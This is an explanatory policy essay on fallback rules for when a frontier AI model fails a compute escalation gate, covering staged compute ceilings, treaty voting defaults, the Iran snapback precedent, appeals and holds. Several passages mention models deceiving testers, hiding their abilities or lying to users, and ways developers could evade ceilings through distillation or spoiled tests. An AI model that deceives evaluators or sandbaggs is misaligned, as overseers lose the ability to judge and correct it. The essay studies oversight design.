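# Fallback rules when a frontier AI model fails a compute escalation gate

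## What a compute escalation gate is and how a model can fail it

A compute escalation gate is an evaluation that AI models must pass before developers may train larger ones. It would be part of a plan for ending a halt in frontier AI development, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose models. Governments, or companies acting together, would cap the size of training runs and raise the cap in stages, depending on how models trained under the current cap perform in the evaluation. If a model fails, some rule has to settle what happens to the cap and to the model. No such scheme appears to be in force anywhere, and the people who have drafted similar ones have written a lot about the cap but very little about what should happen when a model fails.

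Size here means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), roughly one addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOPS, which measures a machine's speed in operations per second (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need a little over three weeks to perform 10^26.

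Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but before a model is trained, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. Compute is a stand-in that inspectors can check beforehand. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most use a compute threshold as an "initial filter", because more training compute tends to bring more capability and because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, which authorities can find and count. A gate combines a compute limit, applied before a run when only its size is known, with an evaluation afterwards, when there is a model to examine.

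A compute escalation gate is an evaluation that a model trained at the present compute ceiling must pass before the ceiling rises. The ceiling is the largest amount of training compute that any one model may have at a given time, and each planned rise is a step. An illustrative ladder, which no draft or law contains, has ceilings of 10^26, 3×10^26 and 9×10^26 FLOP, so each step triples the ceiling. In this example, models trained at 10^26 FLOP pass, the ceiling rises to 3×10^26, and a developer spends about seventy days on 50,000 H100s training a model at that ceiling. The model then fails the gate to 9×10^26.

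After a model fails the gate, the compute ceiling for the next model can stay at 3×10^26 (a hold) or go back to 10^26 (a step back). The developer may have to restrict the use of the failed model or delete its weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with a copy run it. The failure may also be followed by a second attempt at the gate (a retry) or a decision to go ahead anyway (a waiver). A fallback rule settles some of this in advance. Its most important part is the default, which applies if nobody makes a further decision.

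### Why raise the limit in steps

The simplest reason for a ladder is that we don't know where the danger begins. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may be unable to tell when they have reached a "point of no return", and recommends erring on the side of caution. With a ladder, developers and inspectors can study a model at 3×10^26 before anyone trains one at 9×10^26. If the limit lapsed instead, the first evidence about larger models might come from a model many times larger.

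Stopping a training run too late is also harder to repair than stopping it too early, which loses time. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, by Barnett's figures, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. A government that stops the run too late therefore has to monitor every small cluster that might run a copy.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyzes a further argument mathematically, concerning the chips that accumulate during a halt. If compute did not grow during a pause, a pause in which nobody learned anything would only add risk, by the amount ΔH = δw, where δ is the pause's length and w is the danger per unit of time from the model the lab already holds. But compute does grow, so the lab restarts with more of it than it had when it stopped, and passes the later levels of capability faster than it would have at full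 speed without the pause. A ladder would limit what the lab may do with that stockpile.

This is not clearly a gain. In the paper's main case, the danger of climbing a level grows in proportion to speed, so catching up quickly has a benefit, because the world spends less time exposed to each risky level. A pause lowers total risk if it begins before month 12.8 of the model's timeline and raises it if it begins later. Catching up could itself add risk only if danger grows more than in proportion to speed. This argument for steps therefore depends on either that second assumption or some learning at each ceiling that a fast climb would not allow. A gate's tests are supposed to provide that learning, so the case for a ladder is much weaker if the tests are poor.

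Better algorithms complicate any compute ladder because they reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires. Barnett gives estimates of between 3 and 60 times per year, so a gain equal to one step of the example ladder would take a year at the low end and a little over three months at the high end. A ceiling of 3×10^26 therefore permits stronger models every year it stands. Drafters who want it to keep limiting capability either restrict research as well, as Scher and colleagues do, or provide for frequent revision. Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals for review once a year and one for review every couple of months.

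### Four kinds of failure, and the false alarm

A failed gate is a formal finding that the model did not pass, or that the evidence was too weak to show that it did. Evaluators often use "fail" in the opposite sense. Many tests check for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon, and a model that "fails" such a test could not do the dangerous thing and is probably safe in that respect.

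That finding can rest on quite different facts. The model trained at 3×10^26 may be too capable for its safeguards, meaning the access limits, monitoring, filters and protection against theft that are supposed to limit harm from it. Suppose it can guide a novice through the hard parts of making a pathogen, and determined users can get past the filters meant to block such requests. The model may be behaving just as its developer intended. The safeguards have to improve, and until they do, the natural response is to restrict who can use the model and for what. The same model could pass later without any change to its weights.

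Safeguards of this sort are hard to judge from one round of tests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a system that testers attacked for a combined 3,000 hours. They often got harmful output from it, but no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

A model that behaves in ways its developer cannot correct is a different problem. Scher and colleagues note that current models exploit unintended solutions to their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts to stop it. The model in the example might deceive its testers, and post-training (further training after the first large run, such as reinforcement learning) might make the deception rarer without removing it. Filters aimed at malicious users would do little to help, and a larger model made by the same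 method may well have the same problem. The finding is therefore relevant to the compute ceiling for everyone who uses that method, and a sensible rule would require developers to change how they train before allowing another attempt.

Sometimes even competent testers cannot tell whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of prompts can shift results significantly, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not consider evaluations able to certify a system as safe. An inconclusive result calls for more evidence: longer testing, better tests, perhaps a trial with human participants. Whether the gate stays shut in the meantime depends on who carries the burden of proof, and the literature is split on that. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Andrea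 Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". An inconclusive test would open the gate under Righetti's assumption but keep it shut under Miotti and Wasil's approach, which the definition of a failed gate given above follows. This seems right for a scheme that follows a halt, because otherwise the tests least able to detect danger would allow the most steps to go ahead.

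Finally, the tests may not have been run properly. The testers may have had two days when the protocol required thirty, examined an earlier version of the model, or never seen the training data. Nobody has learned anything about the model in these cases, so the remedy is to rerun the tests as the protocol requires. But it matters who caused the problem. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that does not give inspectors sufficient access to its data can lose permission for the training run. Without a penalty like this, a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to spoil the test so that it can try again.

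These failures can occur together. When a model hides its abilities from testers, the test is inconclusive because of a behaviour that the developer has not corrected. Under a rule that addressed only the missing evidence, the developer would run more of the same tests.

A safe model can also fail the gate, and at the time this false alarm looks like one of the four failures above. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's example of a model that answers biology questions well but could not help a non-expert make a weapon. If the example gate relied on such questions, a harmless model could keep the ceiling at 3×10^26 and prevent whatever benefits larger models would have brought. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who would use broad capability tests to adjust compute thresholds, advise a substantial safety margin until the tests improve. That is reasonable, but a wider margin leads to more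 false alarms as well as fewer wrongful passes.

Finke expects companies to work to meet a condition for higher limits, whatever the condition is meant to ensure. He also warns that someone who wants the limits to stay could spend resources to keep them, even by instigating incidents. People discover a false alarm only by checking again, so fallback rules handle false alarms best when they allow for a second check.

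### What the existing drafts offer

Finke comes closest to describing a ladder of rising compute limits. He assumes an agreement among the NATO states and China that caps training compute, and he models its loosening as "a series of gradual increases" in the cap. He calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and one that definitively ends the agreement a termination condition. He surveyed eight treaty cases, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mainly regulate how a single state may withdraw. He writes that the mechanism for weakening or ending limits on AI has "received little attention".

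He judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risk has really been dealt with, even when people try to game it. Sovereignty is how much freedom the signatories keep, including a plausible way out. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell, without dispute, that the moment has come. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used something similar with success. That is also the order in which he tentatively ranks them. His ratings are these:

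| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents for a time | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One joint AI project for the whole world | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry after a set number of years | Low | Medium | High | High |
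| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Leaving the conditions to be specified later | n/a | High | n/a | Medium |

A gate falls under "progress in preparedness", Finke's term for safety research together with society's readiness for stronger AI. This is the only row in his table with high accuracy. There he sketches, but does not recommend, two conditions that resemble a gate. In the first, a model above a set capability level produces no harmful output when testers attack it. In the second, researchers can explain a model's outputs through a complete set of understandable features.

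Finke recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit and propose them to the parties. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The limit presumably stays the same until a condition is met, which amounts to a hold. Finke gives no rule for lowering the limit after a bad result, for dealing with the model that produced it, or for trying again.

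The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets fixed thresholds. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the lowest ceiling in the example, and they placed it slightly below the compute of near-frontier models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24. A technical body may change the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China. It also evaluates models from the monitored band, partly to adjust the thresholds. The treaty therefore has most of the parts of a gate, but it doesn't specify which evaluation result would lead to which threshold change.

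The closest that draft comes to a fallback rule is a power to pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the technical body deems it safe to proceed, with no end date or criteria for that decision. It treats a model that is too capable for its safeguards the same as one its developer cannot correct. Scher and colleagues list only what the conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether "may include", such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. They also describe a staged plan, but its stages lead from transparency measures up to the ban.

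Neither Finke nor Scher and colleagues gives a full set of rules for a failed step. Other proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues set several thresholds. Above one, only a joint international laboratory may develop models, and above a higher one, nobody may. These limits depend on a model's size, not on whether it passes a test. Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They also discuss coordinated pausing, in which developers stop together after a bad evaluation.

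### Proposals from governments and companies since October 2026

No government appears to have adopted or proposed a ladder of this kind by early December 2026. The closest legislation is the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September and which remains in committee. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would stop work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, and the department's head would adjust the threshold every year. The pause would therefore end once the department was ready, regardless of how any model had performed in tests. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A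 new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, but the bill does not arrange these responses in steps. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The graduated scale in the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers responses to incidents, from slowing a system to shutting it down. Lieu said in October that slowing AI development is not an option (MeriTalk, *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*).

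*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue includes a channel for warnings about serious incidents and an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement includes this. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Shared testing practices could one day inform a compute escalation gate, but none of these reports mentions a limit on training compute.

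The closest match to a compute escalation gate is OpenAI's proposal of 30 November for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could move as safeguards improve and that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The thresholds are based on capability instead of compute, and the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. As reported, the proposal contains no rule for a developer that tries to demonstrate its safeguards and fails, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that it does not settle enforcement or the role of governments. OpenAI proposes measuring capability with perplexity, which is based on how well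 a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a developer and an outside tester could disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold.

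## Who declares a failure, and what applies when the parties disagree

A developer whose model fails a gate has good reason to dispute the result, and its government may well take its side. If the decision-makers cannot agree, the default applies. The default also affects the agreements they do reach, since each side compares any offer with what it would get by refusing.

Political economists call this default the reversion point, meaning the outcome that applies if the voters, or the parties to an agreement, adopt no proposal. The term comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), and the argument from their earlier paper, *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official such as a school superintendent puts a single budget to a referendum, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law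 fixes spending at a level the official does not control.

Suppose a typical voter's favourite budget is m, and she minds overspending as much as an equal amount of underspending. If the reversion point r is below m, she will accept any budget up to 2m − r. With m at $100 million and r at $60 million, an official who wants to spend as much as possible can get $140 million. If r is zero, he can get $200 million, twice what she wants, because the alternative is no school at all. If r is $100 million or more, he can get no more than r. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that, for a whole electorate, lowering a reversion point that is below the median voter's favourite budget never reduces the budget that passes, and may increase it.

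Oregon later provided a test. Its law tied the reversion point, the amount a school district could raise without a vote, to the district's 1916 spending plus 6% a year, so it had little to do with what schools currently cost. Before 1987 it was often zero or very low, according to *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal. From 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's nominal spending, which sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion amount.

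The default matters less if someone can keep making proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a legislature in which an agenda setter can make one proposal after another, adapting each to whatever the last vote left in place. In the model, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default was. But nobody can outvote a state that has a veto, so the default probably keeps most of its influence between two such states.

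### Three voting rules for two states

Suppose states A and B share the example ladder. The ceiling is 3×10^26 FLOP, and a model from a developer in A fails the gate to 9×10^26. B accepts the finding, but A calls it a false alarm and wants to proceed. Either state can block a departure from the default, and the resulting ceiling applies to both.

| Rule | Both states want the higher ceiling | Only one does | Neither does |
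|---|---|---|---|
| The ceiling rises only if both agree | 9×10^26 | 3×10^26 | 3×10^26 |
| The ceiling rises unless both object | 9×10^26 | 9×10^26 | 3×10^26 |
| The ceiling falls unless both agree to keep it | 3×10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |

A and B are in the middle column. If the ceiling rises only when both agree, B's refusal keeps both states at 3×10^26, and B doesn't have to prove anything. This rule is useful when A is playing down a real danger, but less useful when the finding was wrong or B wants time to catch up. The ceiling also applies to B's own developers, which will make B reluctant to refuse if they are near the frontier, but hardly at all if they are well behind.

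If the ceiling rises unless both parties object, A can let it rise to 9×10^26 by staying silent, which in effect grants its own developer a waiver. Under this rule, a failure has consequences only if the government of the developer whose model failed concedes it, so the rule is close to useless for the cases that matter most.

If the ceiling falls unless both agree to keep it, B can bring it down to 10^26 by withholding its consent. More likely, B would threaten to do so to win concessions. A has more to lose from refusing B's terms than it would under a hold, so by Romer and Rosenthal's logic it will accept worse ones. B could offer to keep the ceiling at 3×10^26 if A's developer withdraws the failed model from public use and lets B's inspectors examine it. But a state whose developers are behind could also use a doubtful finding to slow down the leader. The rule seems reasonable only if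 starting the vote requires something more reliable than one state's word.

Under all three rules, the outcome depends only on how A and B vote, not on the test result. They could agree to raise the ceiling after a failure, and B could block a rise after a clean pass. For the gate to matter, the result has to change which rule applies. For example, the ceiling could rise after a pass unless both parties object, and after a failure only if both agree. This would prevent B from blocking a rise alone after a pass and A from forcing one alone after a failure. It would also give the parties a reason to dispute whether the model had passed.

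Each agreed ceiling also becomes the default if the next negotiation fails. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, model politics of this kind, where nobody knows who will later have the power to propose or veto changes. They find that today's agenda setter takes less than she could get when future proposers and veto players are likely to be on the same side, whether for or against reform. Similarly, if lowering the ceiling on a ladder needs both states' consent, a cautious government may refuse to raise it to 9×10^26, even if it would have accepted that step as a one-year trial, because the other state could then keep the ceiling there.

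### Can a state undo a pause on its own developer?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to test this reasoning. It creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, with the technical body below it, led by a Director-General. Council proposals fail without consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. If either state objects to raising a compute threshold, the threshold therefore stays where it is. Their commentary presents this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits.

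The articles and commentary leave unclear whether silence counts as consent. The articles let Council members veto threshold changes proposed by the technical body, which suggests that a change passes if nobody objects, but the commentary refers to consensus. If a government is too slow or divided to respond, the change would pass under the first reading but not the second.

Lowering a threshold is nearly as hard. The Director-General may change one immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can refuse. A run at 3×10^26 FLOP takes about seventy days in the example ladder, so a developer could wait for an emergency reduction to lapse and finish a month late. The draft does not forbid the Director-General from issuing a new reduction on day thirty-one, and one state could not remove her for it,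 since recalling her requires Council consensus. But the Council may renew her four-year term once, and renewal presumably needs both states as well, which gives her a reason not to try.

The thirty days of protection apply to compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not to pause orders. If monitoring turns up worrying behaviour and the technical body orders a Chinese or American developer to pause, that developer's government can apparently veto the order the same day. The wording leaves a little doubt, because one paragraph gives the Council a veto over the technical body's "recommendations", and an order to stop is not a recommendation. But the next paragraph gives each member a veto over the body's "decisions", and the commentary adds that these decisions must survive a veto by any member. No clause makes a member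 stand aside when its own developer is involved.

The other state has much more control over the developer's next run than over the present one. Inspectors from both states must approve each monitored run in writing before training starts, and either side may withhold approval or demand changes, but no clause lets an inspector withdraw an approval once training has begun. The other state could also lodge a formal concern, which the first state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to the Council, where the first state can block both a finding of violation and a challenge inspection of the site.

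The next step is what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions, which a state may take by itself on credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty. They range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies, a state should first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. The first state would reply that there was no breach, since both sides had approved the run and no valid pause order existed. It seems unlikely that anyone would bomb a data centre over a disputed test result, so a failed gate needs a smaller remedy.

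Another clause in the draft offers a better approach. If a party discovers a training run above the permitted threshold, it must report and halt the run, which may resume only with the technical body's approval. The treaty itself requires the halt, so there is no order to veto, but the other state can veto the decision to resume. A rule for failed gates could work the same way. The treaty would require further training to stop after a failure, and the two governments would decide only whether to restart it. Either government could then veto the restart but not the stop.

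Requiring the interested state to abstain would be simpler, but with two members on the Council, it would leave the decision to that state's main rival. Enlarging the Council would reduce the rival's influence, but under the present wording it would also give every new member the power to cancel a pause.

Finke's proposal seems to have a different default, in which the limit lapses if the parties agree neither on conditions for relaxing it nor on an extension within the five years. This would give the state most eager to resume training, and its developers, more bargaining power as the fifth year approached. The developers could spend the last months preparing larger runs, a problem Finke notes in discussing fixed time limits.

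### The reversed vote on Iran

The best-known test of a rule that restores restrictions unless the voters agree to keep them lifted involved Iran's nuclear programme, and it shows what such a rule can do when powerful states object. In July 2015, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear agreement between Iran, Germany, the European Union and the Council's five permanent members: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. The resolution also provided for an end to earlier UN sanctions. Any permanent member can veto a resolution, so under an ordinary procedure Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions if Iran later broke the agreement.

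Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), lets any state that takes part in the agreement notify the Security Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance". The Council must then vote within thirty days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, rather than on one to restore the sanctions. If no member has submitted a draft after ten days, the Council's president must do so, which prevents members from stalling by withholding one. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day. A veto can therefore only stop the relief from continuing, and a state that opposes sanctions needs a majority that no permanent member vetoes. This procedure is called snapback. The EU's deficit rules use a related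 procedure.

The same resolution has a clause with the opposite default. A joint commission of the participants could recommend that states be allowed to take part in certain nuclear-related activities with Iran, and its recommendation counted as approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days. A single permanent member could therefore protect the approval by vetoing the rejection, and the drafters evidently understood the effect of each default.

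Britain, France and Germany started the thirty-day process on 28 August 2025, as The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports. The resolution itself was due to expire on 18 October, so they had to give notice by mid-September for the thirty days to run in full. On 19 September the resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months, to 18 April 2026, and lost by the same count. This meant the sanctions would return, according to UN News' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). Under the resolution's terms, they returned at the end of 27 September.

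The procedure worked as designed. Two permanent members opposed the outcome but could not veto it, so they denied that the procedure had ever started. Before the vote, Russia argued that there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for it and that the three European governments were themselves "chronic violators" of the agreement. China pointed to disagreement within the Council over whether anyone had validly invoked the mechanism, and blamed the crisis on the earlier American withdrawal from the agreement. Britain answered that the resolution required only a participant's notification. These exchanges are in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

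The parties still disagreed a week later. After the second vote, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," and maintained that Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions "null and void". Britain said that every UN member was obliged to apply them.

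Much of this dispute goes back to the trigger, which required only one state's belief and no confirmation from a neutral body. France did cite reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that Iran had exceeded the agreement's limits, but the resolution did not require such a report. Nobody had the authority to decide whether Iran had met the Europeans' conditions for supporting an extension, either. They had asked Iran to resume cooperation with the inspectors, answer questions about its enriched uranium and return to serious negotiations. Russia pointed to an agreement that Iran and the IAEA had signed in Cairo on 9 September as progress on these points. France replied that Iran still had not disclosed the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

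The same dispute could arise under a ladder, and would probably be worse. If A insists that the ceiling never fell, and the chips are in A's data centres, a reversed vote changes only the legal position. Finke, like Scher and colleagues, mentions a technical counterpart that would let states physically stop one another's AI hardware. In one version, the chips would need continued approval from several governments to keep running, so refusing to renew the approval would stop them whatever A thought of the vote. Scher and colleagues leave such locks out of their draft, and Finke assumes that they do not exist.

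The snapback also had a drawback that its drafters could foresee. The resolution notes Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments. Other governments may hesitate to let a step back happen if it gives the state it hurts most a reason to leave the agreement.

### Who should make the finding

If one government's word is too weak a basis, someone else has to make the finding, and each candidate has a weakness. The developer knows its model best because it has the training data, the logs and the staff who have watched the model misbehave. But its report that the model passed deserves much less trust than a report that it failed, which is believable because it goes against the developer's own interests. It therefore seems sensible to act on a reported failure without waiting for confirmation.

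An outside evaluator has less to gain from a pass than the developer does, but may still have some incentive to give one if the developer pays for the tests and could hire someone else next time. The evaluator also depends on the developer for access, and although it can publish a finding, it cannot stop a training run on its own. A national regulator can stop a run and can usually compel a company to produce documents, but it answers to a government that may regard the company as a strategic asset. If each state certifies its own developers, the effect is much like the rule under which the ceiling rises unless both states object, because each state can prevent a finding against its own developer.

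The remaining option is for an international body to declare the failure. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may require tests of any model trained under declared conditions. It chooses the methods, and its own officials run the tests at its own sites or monitored ones. It may give states a summary of the results, but states can access models they did not train only if the owner agrees. However, another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If that article prevails, both governments could check a finding. This would make an honest finding harder to dismiss, but it could also produce two official interpretations of the same results.

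Finke gives two reasons why governments may reject the judgement of an international council of experts even when the council is competent. They may weigh the risks differently, with one government worrying mostly about unemployment and another about AI systems that escape control. They may also all be more cautious than the council, or all less cautious. He suggests that the council might instead judge progress on specific questions the governments chose in advance. For a gate, the evaluators would judge whether testers got past the safeguards within an agreed number of hours, and the governments that wrote the rule would decide how much risk is acceptable. Narrow questions leave less room for dispute, though people can still contest the answers.

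Another possibility is to require a pass from all four evaluators, so that a failure declared by any of them keeps the gate shut. Suppose each wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time and misses a dangerous one 30% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all four miss a dangerous model is then 0.3^4, or about 0.8%, while the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. In practice, both the reduction in misses and the increase in false alarms would be smaller, because the evaluators would probably use similar tests and make the same mistakes. Requiring four passes still seems reasonable if a false alarm causes a delay of only a few months and can be corrected, which depends on the appeal process.

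### Appeals

Scher and colleagues give the developer no way to appeal. Only states may raise a concern, which eventually reaches the Council. The Council may ask the technical body for more documents or a closed technical session, but it has no deadline for deciding. They modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but shortened the time limit for an answer from ten days to five. The Convention also encourages its members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice where appropriate. Scher and colleagues note this in their commentary, but their own article does not mention a court.

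A developer should be able to challenge a finding without its government's help, if only because governments will have other interests to bargain over. The Iran resolution let the notifying state cancel the process by declaring the matter resolved. That is a reasonable way to end a dispute between states, but under a compute gate it would let the notifying state drop a well-founded finding in exchange for a tariff concession. If a technical body made the finding, only that body or an appeal panel should be able to withdraw it.

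Appeals also need different kinds of review. If a developer complains that the testers had the wrong version of the model, a panel could check the records, settle the matter in days and order the test repeated. A dispute over what the results show needs specialists who took no part in the original test. Developers will also complain that the tests changed after they had committed to a run, and they could be right, since this draft lets the technical body update its methods at any time. Fixing the tests when the inspectors approve the run would prevent this, but it would give the developer months to train towards them. A compromise is to publish the dangers that the tests will cover and the standard of proof, but keep the test items secret.

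A failure finding should stand while the developer appeals it, with the ceiling on training compute kept at 3×10^26 FLOP. If the ceiling rose during the appeal, a developer could escape the failure by appealing and then prolonging the case, since the panel cannot untrain the larger model. Keeping the ceiling in place delays a developer that was wrongly failed, but it can recover from that delay. The finding should also stand if the panel splits evenly or does not answer in time. Because the developer bears the delay, it can fairly ask for a deadline and a panel with an odd number of members.

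## Holding at the current compute level

After a model trained at 3×10^26 FLOP fails the gate to 9×10^26, the mildest response is to keep the ceiling at 3×10^26. On its own, a hold only forbids training a model with more compute than that. Developers can still do a lot within the limit, including some work that makes models more capable.

### What developers may still do

Further training of the failed model is the hardest case, because it could worsen whatever made the model fail but is also one of the main ways to fix it. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that the developer stop all training of the model, including fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training the model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly). Yet they also suggest that the developer use these two methods to make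 the model safer during the pause. Presumably they mean to allow repairs and forbid all other training. The two are hard to separate because, as they note, learning from human feedback can make a model more capable as well as safer. They suggest restricting the data and compute for safety work during a pause, and limiting how much capability it may add.

The ceiling can also accidentally rule out repairs if post-training counts towards it, because a model that has used all 3×10^26 FLOP has none left. The rule therefore needs a separate allowance for post-training. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets this at a tenth of the training limit. A tenth of the example ceiling is 3×10^25 FLOP, or about a week of computing on 50,000 H100s.

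A developer could make a model much more capable with that week. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. The second had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and took longer to answer. It scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original training compute, though OpenAI has not published the figure and o1 may not derive from GPT-4o. The allowance should therefore cover only repairs, and testers should measure the model's capabilities before and after them.

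New runs at the held ceiling raise a different problem, because the developer can use one model to improve another. A run of 9×10^26 FLOP would have occupied those 50,000 chips for about 210 days. Under a hold, the developer could spend the same 210 days training three models at 3×10^26 FLOP, one after another, and use one to teach the next. This technique is called distillation. A student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs and gains more capability per FLOP than it would from ordinary training. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. According to Epoch AI, existing policies typically count only the student's training, so a student trained with 3×10^26 FLOP could benefit from another 3×10^26 spent on its teacher without either run breaking the ceiling. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would close this gap,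 but the rule would also have to cover cases where one teacher is used to train ten students.

Other models can contribute in similar ways, by writing training text for the new model or scoring its answers during reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text, while President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not. Epoch AI found that neither approach captures everything that now makes models more capable.

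There are still good reasons to allow new runs. If the model failed because its training method produces behaviour that nobody can correct, the remedy may be to train a new model from scratch with a different method. Other developers may also have models that passed.

A ceiling on training compute does not limit the compute used to run a model. A developer can get better results from the failed model without further training by letting it run longer on each task or by connecting it to web search and programming tools. Only restrictions on how the model is used can prevent these gains.

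A hold is least able to contain research on better algorithms. Alaga and Schuett would stop developers from publishing research related to the failed model, so that others could not quickly build something similar. They are less sure about stopping the research itself. The failed model may also be good at algorithms research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026). His waiting period would apply to every new model, but during a hold it could reasonably last until the failed model passes.

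### What a hold costs

The cost of idle hardware is easy to overstate, because the chips will seldom stand idle while the developer can use them to serve existing models to paying customers. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, 50,000 of them cost about $1.6 billion. If the owner spreads this over five years, an idle week wastes about $6 million, not counting buildings and staff. Alaga and Schuett pass on earlier advice that developers should plan how to fill vacant computing time and avoid promising release dates.

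Delay probably costs more. Alaga and Schuett expect that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue and weaken its market position. Customers also wait longer for a better model, with no safety benefit if the failure was a false alarm. But developers can bear short delays. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's main training run by six weeks, although no gate required it to.

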